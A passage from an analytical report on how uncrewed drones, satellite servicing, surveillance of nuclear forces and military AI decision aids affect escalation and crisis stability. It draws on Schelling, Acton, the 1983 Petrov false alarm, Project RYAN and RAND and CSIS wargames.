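Uncrewed craft could also make a blockade harder to enforce. If a garrison needs ten loads and an opponent stops 40% of the boats, a navy that sends 17 small uncrewed boats, each carrying one load, can expect about ten to arrive. A single large ship may deliver everything or nothing. A garrison that trusts its supply can wait, so its government has less reason to send warships. However, the navy would lose about seven boats on each run, and there would be many more encounters in which something could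 go wrong.

The best evidence on such losses concerns other kinds of drone. CEPA, a Washington think tank, studied uncrewed craft in the Arctic through interviews and a crisis exercise. It found that they are broadly perceived to have a limited escalatory effect there, and noted that the major shootdowns of drones between states over the past two decades did not lead directly to escalation. But it also found that governments and military planners do not share an understanding of how uncrewed systems affect a crisis. There is no well-documented peacetime case of the loss of an uncrewed supply craft leading to escalation, but too few states have used such craft near a rival for that to be very reassuring.

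### Satellites that refuel other satellites

Satellites often run out of fuel while their electronics still work, so refuelling could keep expensive ones in service for years longer. The servicing satellite has to match its target's orbit, approach slowly and dock. A satellite sent to damage another could make the same approach and then push it, grab it or jam its signals.

The US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, current as of July 2026, describes Chinese "inspection and repair" satellites as systems that could also be used as weapons. In 2022 one of them, Shijian-21 (SJ-21), towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. This removed a hazard from a crowded orbit and showed that SJ-21 can capture and move a satellite that is not helping it to dock.

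China launched a second satellite, SJ-25, in January 2025 to test refuelling. On 13 June the tracking company COMSPOC observed it within a kilometre of SJ-21 and said the two had "possibly docked" (Breaking Defense). In *The Counterspace Surge*, an article for the Secure World Foundation, a US organisation that studies space security, Samson and Brett (2026) conclude that the two satellites docked and undocked in the second half of 2025 and are thought to have transferred fuel. China had made no public statement about this, so the foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* calls it a "likely" refuelling experiment. The pair probably separated in mid-January 2026, according to China in Space's *Shijian-25 and Shijian-21 Are Going Their Separate Ways in Geostationary Space*.

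In September 2026, the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported in *Космическая бензоколонка* (2026) that a journal article credited SJ-25 with transferring about 142 kilograms of fuel to a BeiDou navigation satellite in February 2025, enough to extend that satellite's life by about eight years. The article mentioned the operation only as an example and gave no engineering details. Samson and Brett thought a transfer to SJ-21 later in 2025 would have been a first, but they were wrong if the February operation took place. Independent tracking supports the later docking much better, so the February transfer is best treated as unconfirmed.

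The likely choice of SJ-21 as the receiver matters for security because SJ-21 is a tug, and more fuel lets it approach more satellites, whereas refuelling a navigation satellite would just keep it broadcasting. The argument about longer range therefore applies here too.

In July 2025 two American inspector satellites appeared to move closer to the Chinese pair, according to Fox News. American satellites also made close approaches to other Chinese satellites that year, Samson and Brett note, so Beijing has similar reasons for suspicion. The Pentagon has since hired a company, Quantum Space, to demonstrate orbital refuelling (Jewett 2026, *Quantum Space to Demonstrate Orbital Refueling Under Pentagon Contract*). In September 2026 US Space Command announced that it had held its first exercise with real spacecraft manoeuvring under simulated threats (Tingley 2026, *US military practices orbital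 dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space*).

Observers can misread such activity. In 2008 a Chinese crewed mission released a small inspection satellite, and some concluded that it was testing skills for an anti-satellite attack. Nobody has linked the release to an anti-satellite programme, according to the foundation's *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2024). A 2025 CSIS assessment, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), warned that others could easily confuse commercial servicing with hostile action, which might cause unintended escalation in a crisis.

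No known close approach has so far led to a reported attack, and the visible response to the Chinese docking was closer observation. The foundation also finds that states in current conflicts have used only non-destructive means against space systems, such as jamming and cyberattacks. But governments keep much of what happens in orbit secret, so outsiders may not know about every confrontation.

Satellite servicing allows more time to respond than a drone approaching a warship does. A satellite drifting one degree a day along the geostationary belt covers about 740 kilometres daily, so it would need ten days to reach a satellite ten degrees away. Even the last ten kilometres would take nearly three hours at one metre per second. The other satellite's owner would usually have time to ask what was happening, provided that someone was tracking the approach and knew whom to call.

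Consent also distinguishes servicing from a possible attack more clearly than the satellite's design does. SJ-25 and SJ-21 both belonged to China, so their docking threatened nobody directly. If states agreed not to come within, say, 50 kilometres of each other's satellites without permission, they could check compliance by tracking orbits, without inspecting robotic arms or fuel tanks. Neither the United States nor China would welcome such a rule, perhaps because both would have to give up some of their inspection flights.

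## Surveillance of an opponent's nuclear forces

A state with nuclear weapons deters a nuclear attack by keeping the ability to retaliate after one. Many states protect part of their arsenal by hiding it on trucks that change position or on submarines at sea. An unarmed drone that finds these weapons can endanger them, because a missile crew elsewhere can fire at the position it reports. This can happen even when the drone works as intended and everyone identifies it correctly.

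### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

Schelling asked whether such fears can multiply between two rational players. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side has a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or error, and both sides know these chances. If both are 20%, waiting is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If one side's chance rises above 50%, the other does better by attacking, and the first side, knowing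 this, attacks too. The fears do not build on each other, because neither side chooses to attack unless the basic danger alone is enough to make one of them strike.

The 50% limit comes from the value of a successful surprise attack. If that value is *h*, each side's chance of attacking by mistake has to stay below 1 − *h*. If better surveillance shows the attacker where more of the targets are, and this raises *h* from 0.5 to 0.9, the limit falls to 10%.

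Fear can compound when it changes how a government interprets its warning system. The system may miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. A government that becomes more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. Its opponent then has more reason to be afraid.

Schelling concluded that a state can benefit when its opponent's retaliatory weapons are safe from attack. He compared the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. He therefore thought that missile submarines on both sides might be reassuring, and that a navy should search hard for ways to detect them while hoping that no such way exists.

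### When striking first seems worthwhile

Suppose a state expects a loss of *F* if it strikes first, a loss of *S* if its opponent does, and no loss if peace holds. If it estimates the chance that the opponent will attack as *p*, its expected loss is *p* × *S* if it waits and *F* if it strikes. The state strikes when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*.

When the opponent's forces are secure, a first strike achieves little because the opponent can still retaliate. With *F* at 95 and *S* at 100, the state strikes only if it is more than 95% sure of an attack. If surveillance has exposed the opponent's forces, a first strike can destroy many of them. With *F* at 50 and *S* still at 100, the threshold falls to 50%.

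One side's advantage in surveillance can make both sides more likely to strike first, because the watched state's threshold may fall as well. If its weapons are easy to find, its loss from being struck first might be 125 instead of 100, which lowers its threshold from 95% to 76% even if it has no surveillance of its own. It also knows that the watcher has become readier to strike, so it should raise its estimate of *p*.

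The example leaves out a government's other options, such as moving its weapons, raising their alert level or telephoning its opponent. It assumes that a first strike leads to the same losses whether or not the opponent was about to attack, and that a state which waits safely today will not face the same fear next month. It also assumes that leaders know *F* and *S*, although no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war. A loss of 50 might still mean tens of millions of deaths, so most leaders would probably not strike at 51%. The example shows only that exposure lowers the threshold.

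### Conventional operations that threaten nuclear forces

Leaders may also endanger an opponent's nuclear forces without meaning to. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Barry Posen (1982) warned that the pressures of a large conventional war could drive the superpowers towards decisions neither intended.

His best-known case was the US Navy's Maritime Strategy of the 1980s, which would have sent crewed attack submarines to hunt Soviet missile submarines in northern waters while the war was still conventional. In *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, an interview with Dmitry Filipoff, Posen says this would have made the conventional phase the first phase of an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. Moscow might then have used a nuclear weapon to warn the Americans off.

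Supporters argued that the threat to Soviet missile submarines would help deter a Soviet invasion and would keep Soviet attack submarines at home guarding the missile submarines. Posen replied that the existence of American attack submarines would be enough to keep the Soviet attack submarines there. He accepts that nobody has searched the Soviet archives thoroughly enough to establish whether the strategy deterred anyone.

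Posen feared that the Navy would press to rush its submarines into the Barents Sea at the start of a crisis, because a missile submarine is much easier to follow as it leaves port than to find later. That could have sped up the crisis and started an unnecessary war. A navy with cheap underwater drones could keep them near an opponent's port all year. It would then not need to rush, but the opponent's submarines would be exposed in peacetime too.

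Caitlin Talmadge similarly argues that a conventional war with the United States could give China good reason to fear for its nuclear forces, and that limited nuclear use might then look like its least bad choice despite its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon has accepted part of this argument. Its 2019 report on the Chinese military, quoted in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, acknowledged that attacks on the command centres of China's conventional missiles could "generate nuclear use-or-lose pressures".

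### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China carry many of their long-range missiles on trucks. A passing satellite may photograph a launcher, but the picture soon goes out of date. A truck that can drive 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres after half an hour, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres, and after two hours the area exceeds 31,000. A drone that stays overhead keeps this area close to zero.

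*Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a CSIS study of surveillance technology by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, gives the example of a drone that sees nuclear missiles leaving their garrison. The drone's owner could destroy the missiles, or just the road they are using. But the other side may be moving them only to keep them safe, since a state that knows it is being watched has good reason to disperse its weapons. The drone's owner could mistake that precaution for preparation to launch.

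Surveillance would also make a first strike more efficient. Schelling calculated how many missiles an attacker needs to reduce an opponent to 100 missiles if each shot has a 50% chance of destroying its target. He assumed that the attacker cannot see which missiles it has already destroyed, so it wastes shots on them. The last column below gives the numbers without that assumption, for an attacker that can check the result of every shot.

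| Missiles the opponent has | Shots needed without looking | Shots needed if the attacker can look |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 800 | 600 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 1,400 |

In Schelling's version, larger arsenals on both sides make a first strike much harder. Continuous surveillance weakens that protection without removing it. Looking between shots also gives the opponent time to fire its remaining missiles.

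Experience suggests that hunting launchers is difficult. In the 1991 Gulf War, crewed American and allied aircraft flew more than a thousand missions against Iraq's mobile launchers for conventionally armed Scud missiles. The US Air Force's post-war survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any of them, partly because pilots could not tell launchers from decoys and ordinary trucks. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and Reapers hunted launchers over Iran in 2026. But Iran shot down many of those drones, and the Russian or Chinese interior would be even harder to patrol. Satellites seem more likely than drones to watch launchers there. Drones pose a greater threat to smaller states with weaker air defences.

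### Following submarines

The best-known attempt to follow submarines with an uncrewed vessel is Sea Hunter, a 40-metre American ship. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched it in 2016 under a programme to trail quiet diesel-electric submarines, most of which carry no nuclear weapons. Once another sensor had found a submarine, Sea Hunter would close in and follow it for weeks using active sonar, which sends out sound and listens for the echo. The submarine's crew can hear the pulses, so they would know something was following them.

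The ship cost about $20 million. DARPA expected it to cost $15,000 to $20,000 a day to run, compared with about $700,000 for a destroyer. By early 2019 it had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with nobody aboard apart from brief visits by technicians. The Navy has since used it mainly to learn how uncrewed ships can work with the rest of the fleet, and in 2023 it crossed the Pacific again with three other uncrewed vessels. These voyages are good evidence that a ship can sail long distances largely by itself, but they provide no evidence that it can keep track of a submarine that is trying to escape.

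Newer projects spread the work over many craft. Britain announced a programme called Atlantic Bastion in December 2025, which is meant to combine uncrewed vessels and AI with crewed warships and aircraft to detect Russian submarines and protect undersea cables. In September 2025, Australia ordered a fleet of Ghost Sharks, large underwater drones that do not count as unarmed because they are for strikes as well as surveillance. In a 2020 test, General Atomics used a remotely operated Reaper drone to drop sonobuoys, small floating listening devices, and track a training target that imitates a submarine. No government has publicly reported that an uncrewed craft followed another state's missile submarine throughout a patrol, though a navy that had done so would probably keep it secret.

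Underwater drones would have difficulty finding and following submarines in the open ocean. As a rough example, a drone that travels at 5 kilometres an hour and can detect a submarine 5 kilometres away sweeps 1,200 square kilometres a day. In a patrol area of 3 million square kilometres, 100 such drones would sweep 4% of the area daily, and a submarine they found could easily outrun them. Five drones could cover the full width of a 50-kilometre strait. Hersman and colleagues list nets of slow or stationary underwater drones in such straits as one possible use of the technology.

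Radio waves travel poorly through seawater, so an underwater drone has to come near the surface to report quickly, or send its message by sound to a relay that can. It also has to decide for itself whether it has heard a submarine, a whale or a fishing boat. Autonomy therefore matters more here than in most of the incidents above the surface, where an operator could usually watch and intervene.

### Whether the oceans are becoming transparent

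Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University argued in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that the seas are likely to become transparent by the 2050s, even allowing for progress in hiding submarines. In their account, this would come from combining many cheap sensors for sound and for magnetic, chemical and other traces with software that can pick out a faint pattern no single sensor could identify.

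Owen Cote of MIT took the opposite view in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019, arguing that American submarines were likely to stay hidden. Modern submarines are very quiet, and the sea is noisy and large. People have predicted transparent oceans before. Navies can also use the same technology to defend themselves, for example by sending drones ahead of a submarine to check for followers, or by scattering devices that imitate its sound.

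Geography may matter as much as technology. American submarines can go straight from their bases into the open ocean, but Chinese submarines have to pass through straits between islands to reach the open Pacific, and several of those islands belong to American allies. The sea could therefore become transparent for one side well before it does for the other. In the example above, one side's advantage was enough to lower both thresholds.

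A rival would also have to follow nearly every submarine at once. If a state has four at sea and its rival has a 90% chance of following each, independently of the others, the rival has only a 66% chance of following all four. A submarine that escapes may carry dozens of warheads. But a government whose rival claims a 90% chance of following each submarine may not be reassured by a one-in-three chance that at least one will escape.

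After three workshops in 2017 with specialists in AI and nuclear security, Geist and Lohn concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilising. They add that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that already works. That is plausible, because the system's owner may feel pressure to use an advantage before the opponent finds a remedy, and the opponent may feel pressure to act before the system is finished.

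### Deception

Participants in the same workshops were divided over whether AI could find a state's hidden launchers. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on AI systems that generate realistic fakes, disagreed, arguing that states could fool the software because most learning systems are inherently open to manipulation.

Edward Geist has since developed this second position. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) wrote in *Military Deception* that "technologies of misdirection are winning" against the hope of seeing everything on a battlefield. In his 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist describes "fog-of-war machines", which combine AI-generated images, false signals and radar deception to confuse an opponent. According to Karadeniz (2025), in a review with the same title, Geist thinks total awareness is unreachable because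 any system must still reason from uncertain evidence, a problem that more sensors would not solve.

Suppose a state has 10 real launchers and 40 decoys, and its opponent has 20 weapons that always hit. If the opponent cannot tell them apart, it destroys 4 real launchers on average. If it can, it destroys all 10 with half its weapons. The number of launchers that survive therefore depends on how good the decoys are, and neither side can be sure of that before an attack.

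Deception therefore protects weapons better than it deters an attack. An opponent who has mistaken ten fakes for the real launchers may believe that a first strike would succeed, and discover the mistake only after attacking. To deter, a state has to convince its opponent that it uses decoys without revealing which objects they are. False signals can also make a peaceful state look as if it is preparing to attack. Geist gives a strong answer to the fear that AI will expose every weapon, but he too expects AI to affect stability greatly. According to the library summary of his *Deterrence under uncertainty*, this could happen even if retaliatory forces stay safe.

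### Surveillance that deters or reassures

Surveillance can also prevent attacks. In *Deterrence by Detection*, a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020) propose keeping drones constantly over the places where China or Russia might seize territory before the United States could react. They argue that leaders are less likely to try if they know that someone is watching and can publish what they see. The drones should be easy to spot, because an opponent has to know about them to be deterred. Detection only has to be likely enough to make success doubtful. If an opponent shoots at the drones, that also serves as a warning.

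The plan needs 92 aircraft, half in the western Pacific and half in Europe, and would cost about $1.4 billion a year to operate. Most of the aircraft already exist. They are remotely operated, and about half, the MQ-9s and MQ-1Cs, can carry weapons.

Emily Harding, writing for CSIS in 2021, objected that the idea lacks both the technical capability and a credible will to respond. Her second point gained support in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine even though the United States and Britain had detected and publicised its build-up around the country. Detection did help Ukraine and its supporters prepare. Constant surveillance also does not rule out surprise. IISS points out that Ukrainian forces caught Russia off guard when they entered the Kursk region in August 2024, although drones were watching much of the front.

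Vivek Lall of the Hoover Institution goes further, saying that uncrewed surveillance has already calmed confrontations in Asia because intruders retreat once they know they have been seen. He gives no figures to support this, and he is chief executive of General Atomics Global, part of a company that makes such drones. He acknowledges the objection that a recorded intrusion is harder for either government to ignore, which removes a chance to back down quietly.

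Mahnken and colleagues are concerned with conventional land grabs, but drones watching for them may also see nuclear forces. A patrol looking for landing ships in the South China Sea may pass near Hainan, where China bases its missile submarines. Such a patrol could worry Beijing about its nuclear deterrent even as it reassures Taiwan about the risk of invasion.

Surveillance can also calm unfounded fears of nuclear attack. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Schelling supported the basic idea, since a state that plans no surprise attack gains by letting its opponent see that. But he noted that constant inspection conflicts with concealment, because it also reveals where the weapons are. A hurricane once immobilised much of the American bomber force, for example,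 and it would have been dangerous for Moscow to know exactly when that had happened.

An example with invented figures combines the two effects. Suppose that in a crisis a state puts the chance of attack at 10%. Its drones would detect signs of preparation 90% of the time if an attack were coming and 5% of the time if not. The state's estimate falls to about 1% if the drones detect no signs and rises to 67% if they do.

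| What the drones see | Estimated chance of attack | Opponent's forces secure (strike above 95%) | Opponent's forces exposed (strike above 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signs | 1% | Wait | Wait |
| Signs | 67% | Wait | Strike |

Most of the time the drones would calm the crisis. The danger is confined to the bottom right of the table, where the same surveillance both raises the alarm and locates the missiles to strike. On these figures, a third of such alarms are false. Drones that watched troops and airfields but could not locate hidden missiles would reassure their owner without tempting it to strike, but the owner would find it hard to prove that they had this limit.

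### Sensors with two jobs

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, has studied the growing overlap between nuclear and conventional forces, which he calls entanglement. Much of it involves warning and communications systems. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect both a nuclear attack on the United States and conventional missiles aimed at targets in Europe. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton explains that Russia might attack the satellites to let its conventional missiles get through, but Washington would think that "Russia is preparing for nuclear war."

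*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes three ways in which such an attack can lead to escalation. A state may fear that its own nuclear forces are about to become useless, which is Schelling's problem. It may wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack is imminent ("misinterpreted warning"). Or it may expect no immediate attack but worry that it is losing the sensors it would need to find and destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons later, which gives it an incentive to act before this "damage-limitation window" closes.

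Both sides face this risk. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might bomb them to protect its satellites, and Moscow might mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls such strikes "incidental attacks", because the damage to nuclear command is a by-product of a conventional aim. He thinks the danger has grown because weapons that can hit these targets have improved, more systems serve both nuclear and conventional purposes, and cost-cutting has left the American command system with fewer back-ups. In its 2018 nuclear strategy, the United States threatened possible nuclear retaliation for attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton considers that threat disproportionate and thinks an opponent might dismiss it as bluster.

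Publicly known systems for detecting missile launches rely on satellites and radars, so shooting down a drone is unlikely to blind a state to a nuclear attack. The ambiguity with drones is more about what they are watching. China, Russia and the United States are all developing ways to hunt each other's conventional forces, and some ports house attack submarines beside missile submarines. The crew of a missile submarine that detects an underwater drone outside such a port can't tell which type of submarine it is looking for. Acton and colleagues think this risk may be particularly acute with uncrewed craft, which commanders might use more aggressively.

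An unarmed surveillance drone may also be mistaken for a nuclear weapon. In 2015 Russia revealed plans for Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge nuclear warhead. A coastal state that detects a large unidentified underwater drone may not be able to rule out that it is a similar weapon. The Atlantic Council (2021) describes a more general risk that an enemy unsure whether a dual-capable craft is on a conventional mission may escalate before it finds out.

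Acton's simplest remedy is to make officials aware of the problem, so that they consider innocent explanations for an opponent's attack and expect the opponent to be suspicious of their own attacks. This takes few resources, but it has to happen before a crisis. Acton and colleagues observe that Chinese and Russian officials mostly regard inadvertent escalation as unlikely, and that this belief makes it more likely because leaders who hold it take fewer precautions. Cooperative measures, such as a ban on testing weapons against high-altitude satellites or a norm against hacking nuclear command systems, would require better political relations.

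States can also plan operations whose purpose is harder to misread, which might mean keeping underwater drones away from ports that house both nuclear-armed and attack submarines. Navies would be reluctant to do this, because those ports are the easiest places to start following an attack submarine.

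## How automation shortens the time for decisions

A government that detects what may be an attack has to decide quickly whether it is real. Part of the available time goes on collecting data, analysing it and passing the result to someone with the authority to act. The rest is decision time:

decision time = warning − (sensing + analysis + transmission)

Suppose a state gets 15 minutes' warning of an attack. Its forces spend 5 minutes collecting data, 4 analysing it and 2 sending the results to the leaders, who then have 4 minutes to decide. If software cuts the three steps to 2.5 minutes in total, the leaders have 12.5 minutes.

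The opponent can automate too. If its staff plan and prepare faster, signs of an attack appear later. If that cut the warning from 15 minutes to 6, leaders would have only 3.5 minutes to decide, even with their own software. A state that did the software's work by hand would finish five minutes after the attack arrived.

| Minutes left to decide | Opponent has not automated | Opponent has automated |
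|---|---|---|
| State works by hand | 4 | −5 |
| State has automated | 12.5 | 3.5 |

A state gains time by automating, whether or not its opponent does. But if the figures are the same for both sides and both automate, each has half a minute less than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be slightly better off if neither automated, but neither can inspect the other's software to check whether it has.

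The example simplifies in two ways. Automated staff work does not change a missile's flight time, so it mainly shortens the hours or days of visible preparation before a launch. Automation can also lengthen the warning. If a drone detected the preparations five minutes earlier, the 3.5 minutes would become 8.5.

The time automation saves helps leaders decide only if they use it to think. Armed forces value tempo, how fast a force senses, decides and acts compared with its opponent, so a commander may use the time to act sooner instead. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird warns that military action could move faster than political decisions and leave no time for diplomacy. He adds that acting faster than an opponent can decide is far more dangerous when the opponent has nuclear weapons. His warning concerns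 autonomous weapons, but faster staff work could have a similar effect if leaders feel obliged to keep up with it.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. These were false alarms caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. Software had analysed the satellite data, but no weapon was automated.

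The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had about ten minutes to decide, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. He reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the warning showed only a few missiles, and he expected a real American attack to be large enough to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. Petrov's normal job was fine-tuning the warning system's software, so he knew more about its faults than most officers would have.

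Faster computers could not have sped up the radar check, because ground radars detect a missile only after it has risen above the horizon, several minutes after a satellite could see the launch. If that check takes eight minutes, a government with 15 minutes' warning can wait for it, but one with six minutes cannot.

Petrov's decision was right, but historians dispute how much depended on it. Physics Today says a Soviet counterattack would almost certainly have followed an American nuclear launch. But the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to survive an attack and then retaliate, so its leaders would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. The computer also sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three more command centres would have assessed it. Chatham House describes a more limited danger, that the alarm could have led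 to a preliminary command, which would have readied the system for a launch order without launching anything.

The more limited danger is more convincing, but it was still serious. Soviet forces had shot down the Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. If American intelligence had noticed Soviet nuclear forces preparing to fire, Washington would also have had to judge whether an attack was coming.

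### Project RYAN

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, tried to get more warning by looking for signs of an attack before any missile flew. It called the project RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2018). After he became Soviet leader, he said that the Pershing II missiles due in West Germany could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for missiles fired from the United States.

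A directive of February 1983 gave KGB stations abroad 7 immediate and 13 longer-term tasks. Officers had to find out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. They also had to report at least once every two weeks on the government bodies that would run a nuclear war.

Many of these signs were poor evidence of an attack, and checking many of them produces frequent false alarms. Suppose a station checks 20 signs every two weeks, and each has an independent 5% chance of changing for an innocent reason. About 64% of reports will then include at least one such change. A government that already fears an attack may not expect this, though a careful analyst would.

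The project also had a computer model, created in 1979 to estimate the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators, according to a 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisory board cited in The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. The board thought Moscow's faith in the model helped explain its alarm during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons.

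Historians who have worked in Eastern European archives doubt this. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, uses records of the Stasi, the East German security service, to argue that RYAN began in 1979 as a test of computers in intelligence analysis and did not start operating until 1984. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, calls it a "fledgling research and development project" at the time of Able Archer. He traces the link between RYAN and the exercise to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, thought RYAN was a burdensome waste of time.

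The National Security Archive argues that the scare was real. Shortly after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression. A Soviet missile officer later recalled that his forces had gone on combat alert. But the archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. The CIA (1997) found that the Kremlin exploited the scare for domestic purposes, so public warnings like Ustinov's may overstate what Soviet leaders believed.

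Some Soviet leaders seem to have feared an attack, but the evidence that a computer caused their fear is weak. Andropov was calling for a search for signs of attack in 1981, before the system worked. The reporting offers a sounder lesson, because headquarters asked for signs of an attack and officers abroad had to keep looking for them whether or not they believed one was coming. Software that searches for threats could produce similarly one-sided reports if it isn't also set up to search equally hard for signs of peace.

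### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause equally fast escalation.

An article by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation sets out the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern and did not depend much on Laoshi. China then only watched as the Americans and Japanese held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls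 and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to work without human approval.

China next blockaded Japan, but its AI sent just one destroyer to one port. The American players did not understand why, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of the uncrewed ones. The Americans and Japanese decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a large missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The game ended there, although the American side said it would have considered striking Chinese carriers next.

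Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage, and that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame, but the moves are at least as strong evidence for two other causes. The Americans did not understand what the Chinese AI was trying to do with one destroyer, and a slower AI could have made the same confusing choice. China may also have thought that attacking machines was a low-risk way to apply pressure.

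The game also tests the idea that conflicts escalate less when the losses are machines rather than people. The loss of an uncrewed cargo ship and some uncrewed aircraft did not provoke an immediate missile attack, which fits the theory. But those losses led Japan and the United States to sink a crewed submarine, so the conflict still escalated to killing people.

RAND thought escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack. This was mostly how the American and Japanese side operated in its wargame. The Chinese side had software directing operations and people aboard the vessels. It also kept the initiative, which may tempt armed forces to copy the riskier arrangement.

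RAND suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a government that puts its own people at risk looks more committed. But it also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment. One game is not enough to determine which effect is stronger. RAND called the study exploratory, and its players used destroyers, submarines and missiles throughout, so it is only indirect evidence about unarmed machines.

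### Games about a rival's AI

CSIS ran a more controlled test in 2023, described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear-armed state whose ally was under threat from a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups, only one of which knew how much AI the rival used. The rival's moves were scripted and became steadily more aggressive.

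The groups did not differ measurably in overall strategy or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But after widespread conventional attacks, the players who did not know about the rival's AI chose a stronger conventional response. They had also preferred firmer signals earlier in the crisis, when 60% of their choices were in the middle of the range of severity, compared with 36% in the group that knew.

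Both groups wanted more surveillance of the rival, although some players worried that the rival's automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance aircraft for preparation to attack. CSIS is less worried, because wars are rare and software that learns from past data would usually predict that a surveillance flight is not preparation for an attack. But designers may deliberately make a warning system more sensitive, because one that never predicted rare events would be useless.

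Players who knew about the rival's AI also discussed attacking the systems that supported the rival's decisions, partly to give people on both sides time to respond. This might backfire, because a government whose decision systems are under attack could fear that something worse is coming.

These results are evidence against the claim that the mere presence of AI makes crises more dangerous. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of speed, since the players faced a scripted opponent and did not have to keep pace with a machine. CSIS also recommends repeating the games with more people, including more non-Americans.

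### Software on the staff

Armed forces now use AI for much of the analysis and planning that happens before a decision. In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. It puts satellite pictures, drone video and other reports on a single map and can suggest targets. The same year, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired the American company Scale AI to build a planning tool called Thunderforge, first for the US commands responsible for the Pacific and Europe. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. Ukraine's Delta map lets junior officers act without waiting for headquarters, so such tools can save time even when a person still makes the decision.

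Scale AI recommends that the US military begin with limited staff work, such as drafting possible courses of action, looking up doctrine and analysing wargames, and test the software rigorously. The company sells such software, so its recommendation better reflects what it hopes to supply than what commanders use every day. Little public evidence shows how much time these tools save or how often they change a decision. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and fellow researchers at RAND judge that understanding of how AI will change warfare is still at an early stage.

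James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy, argues that AI decision aids will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. His prediction depends on whether people stop thinking for themselves when software gives them an answer. Psychologists call the tendency to over-trust a machine's output automation bias.

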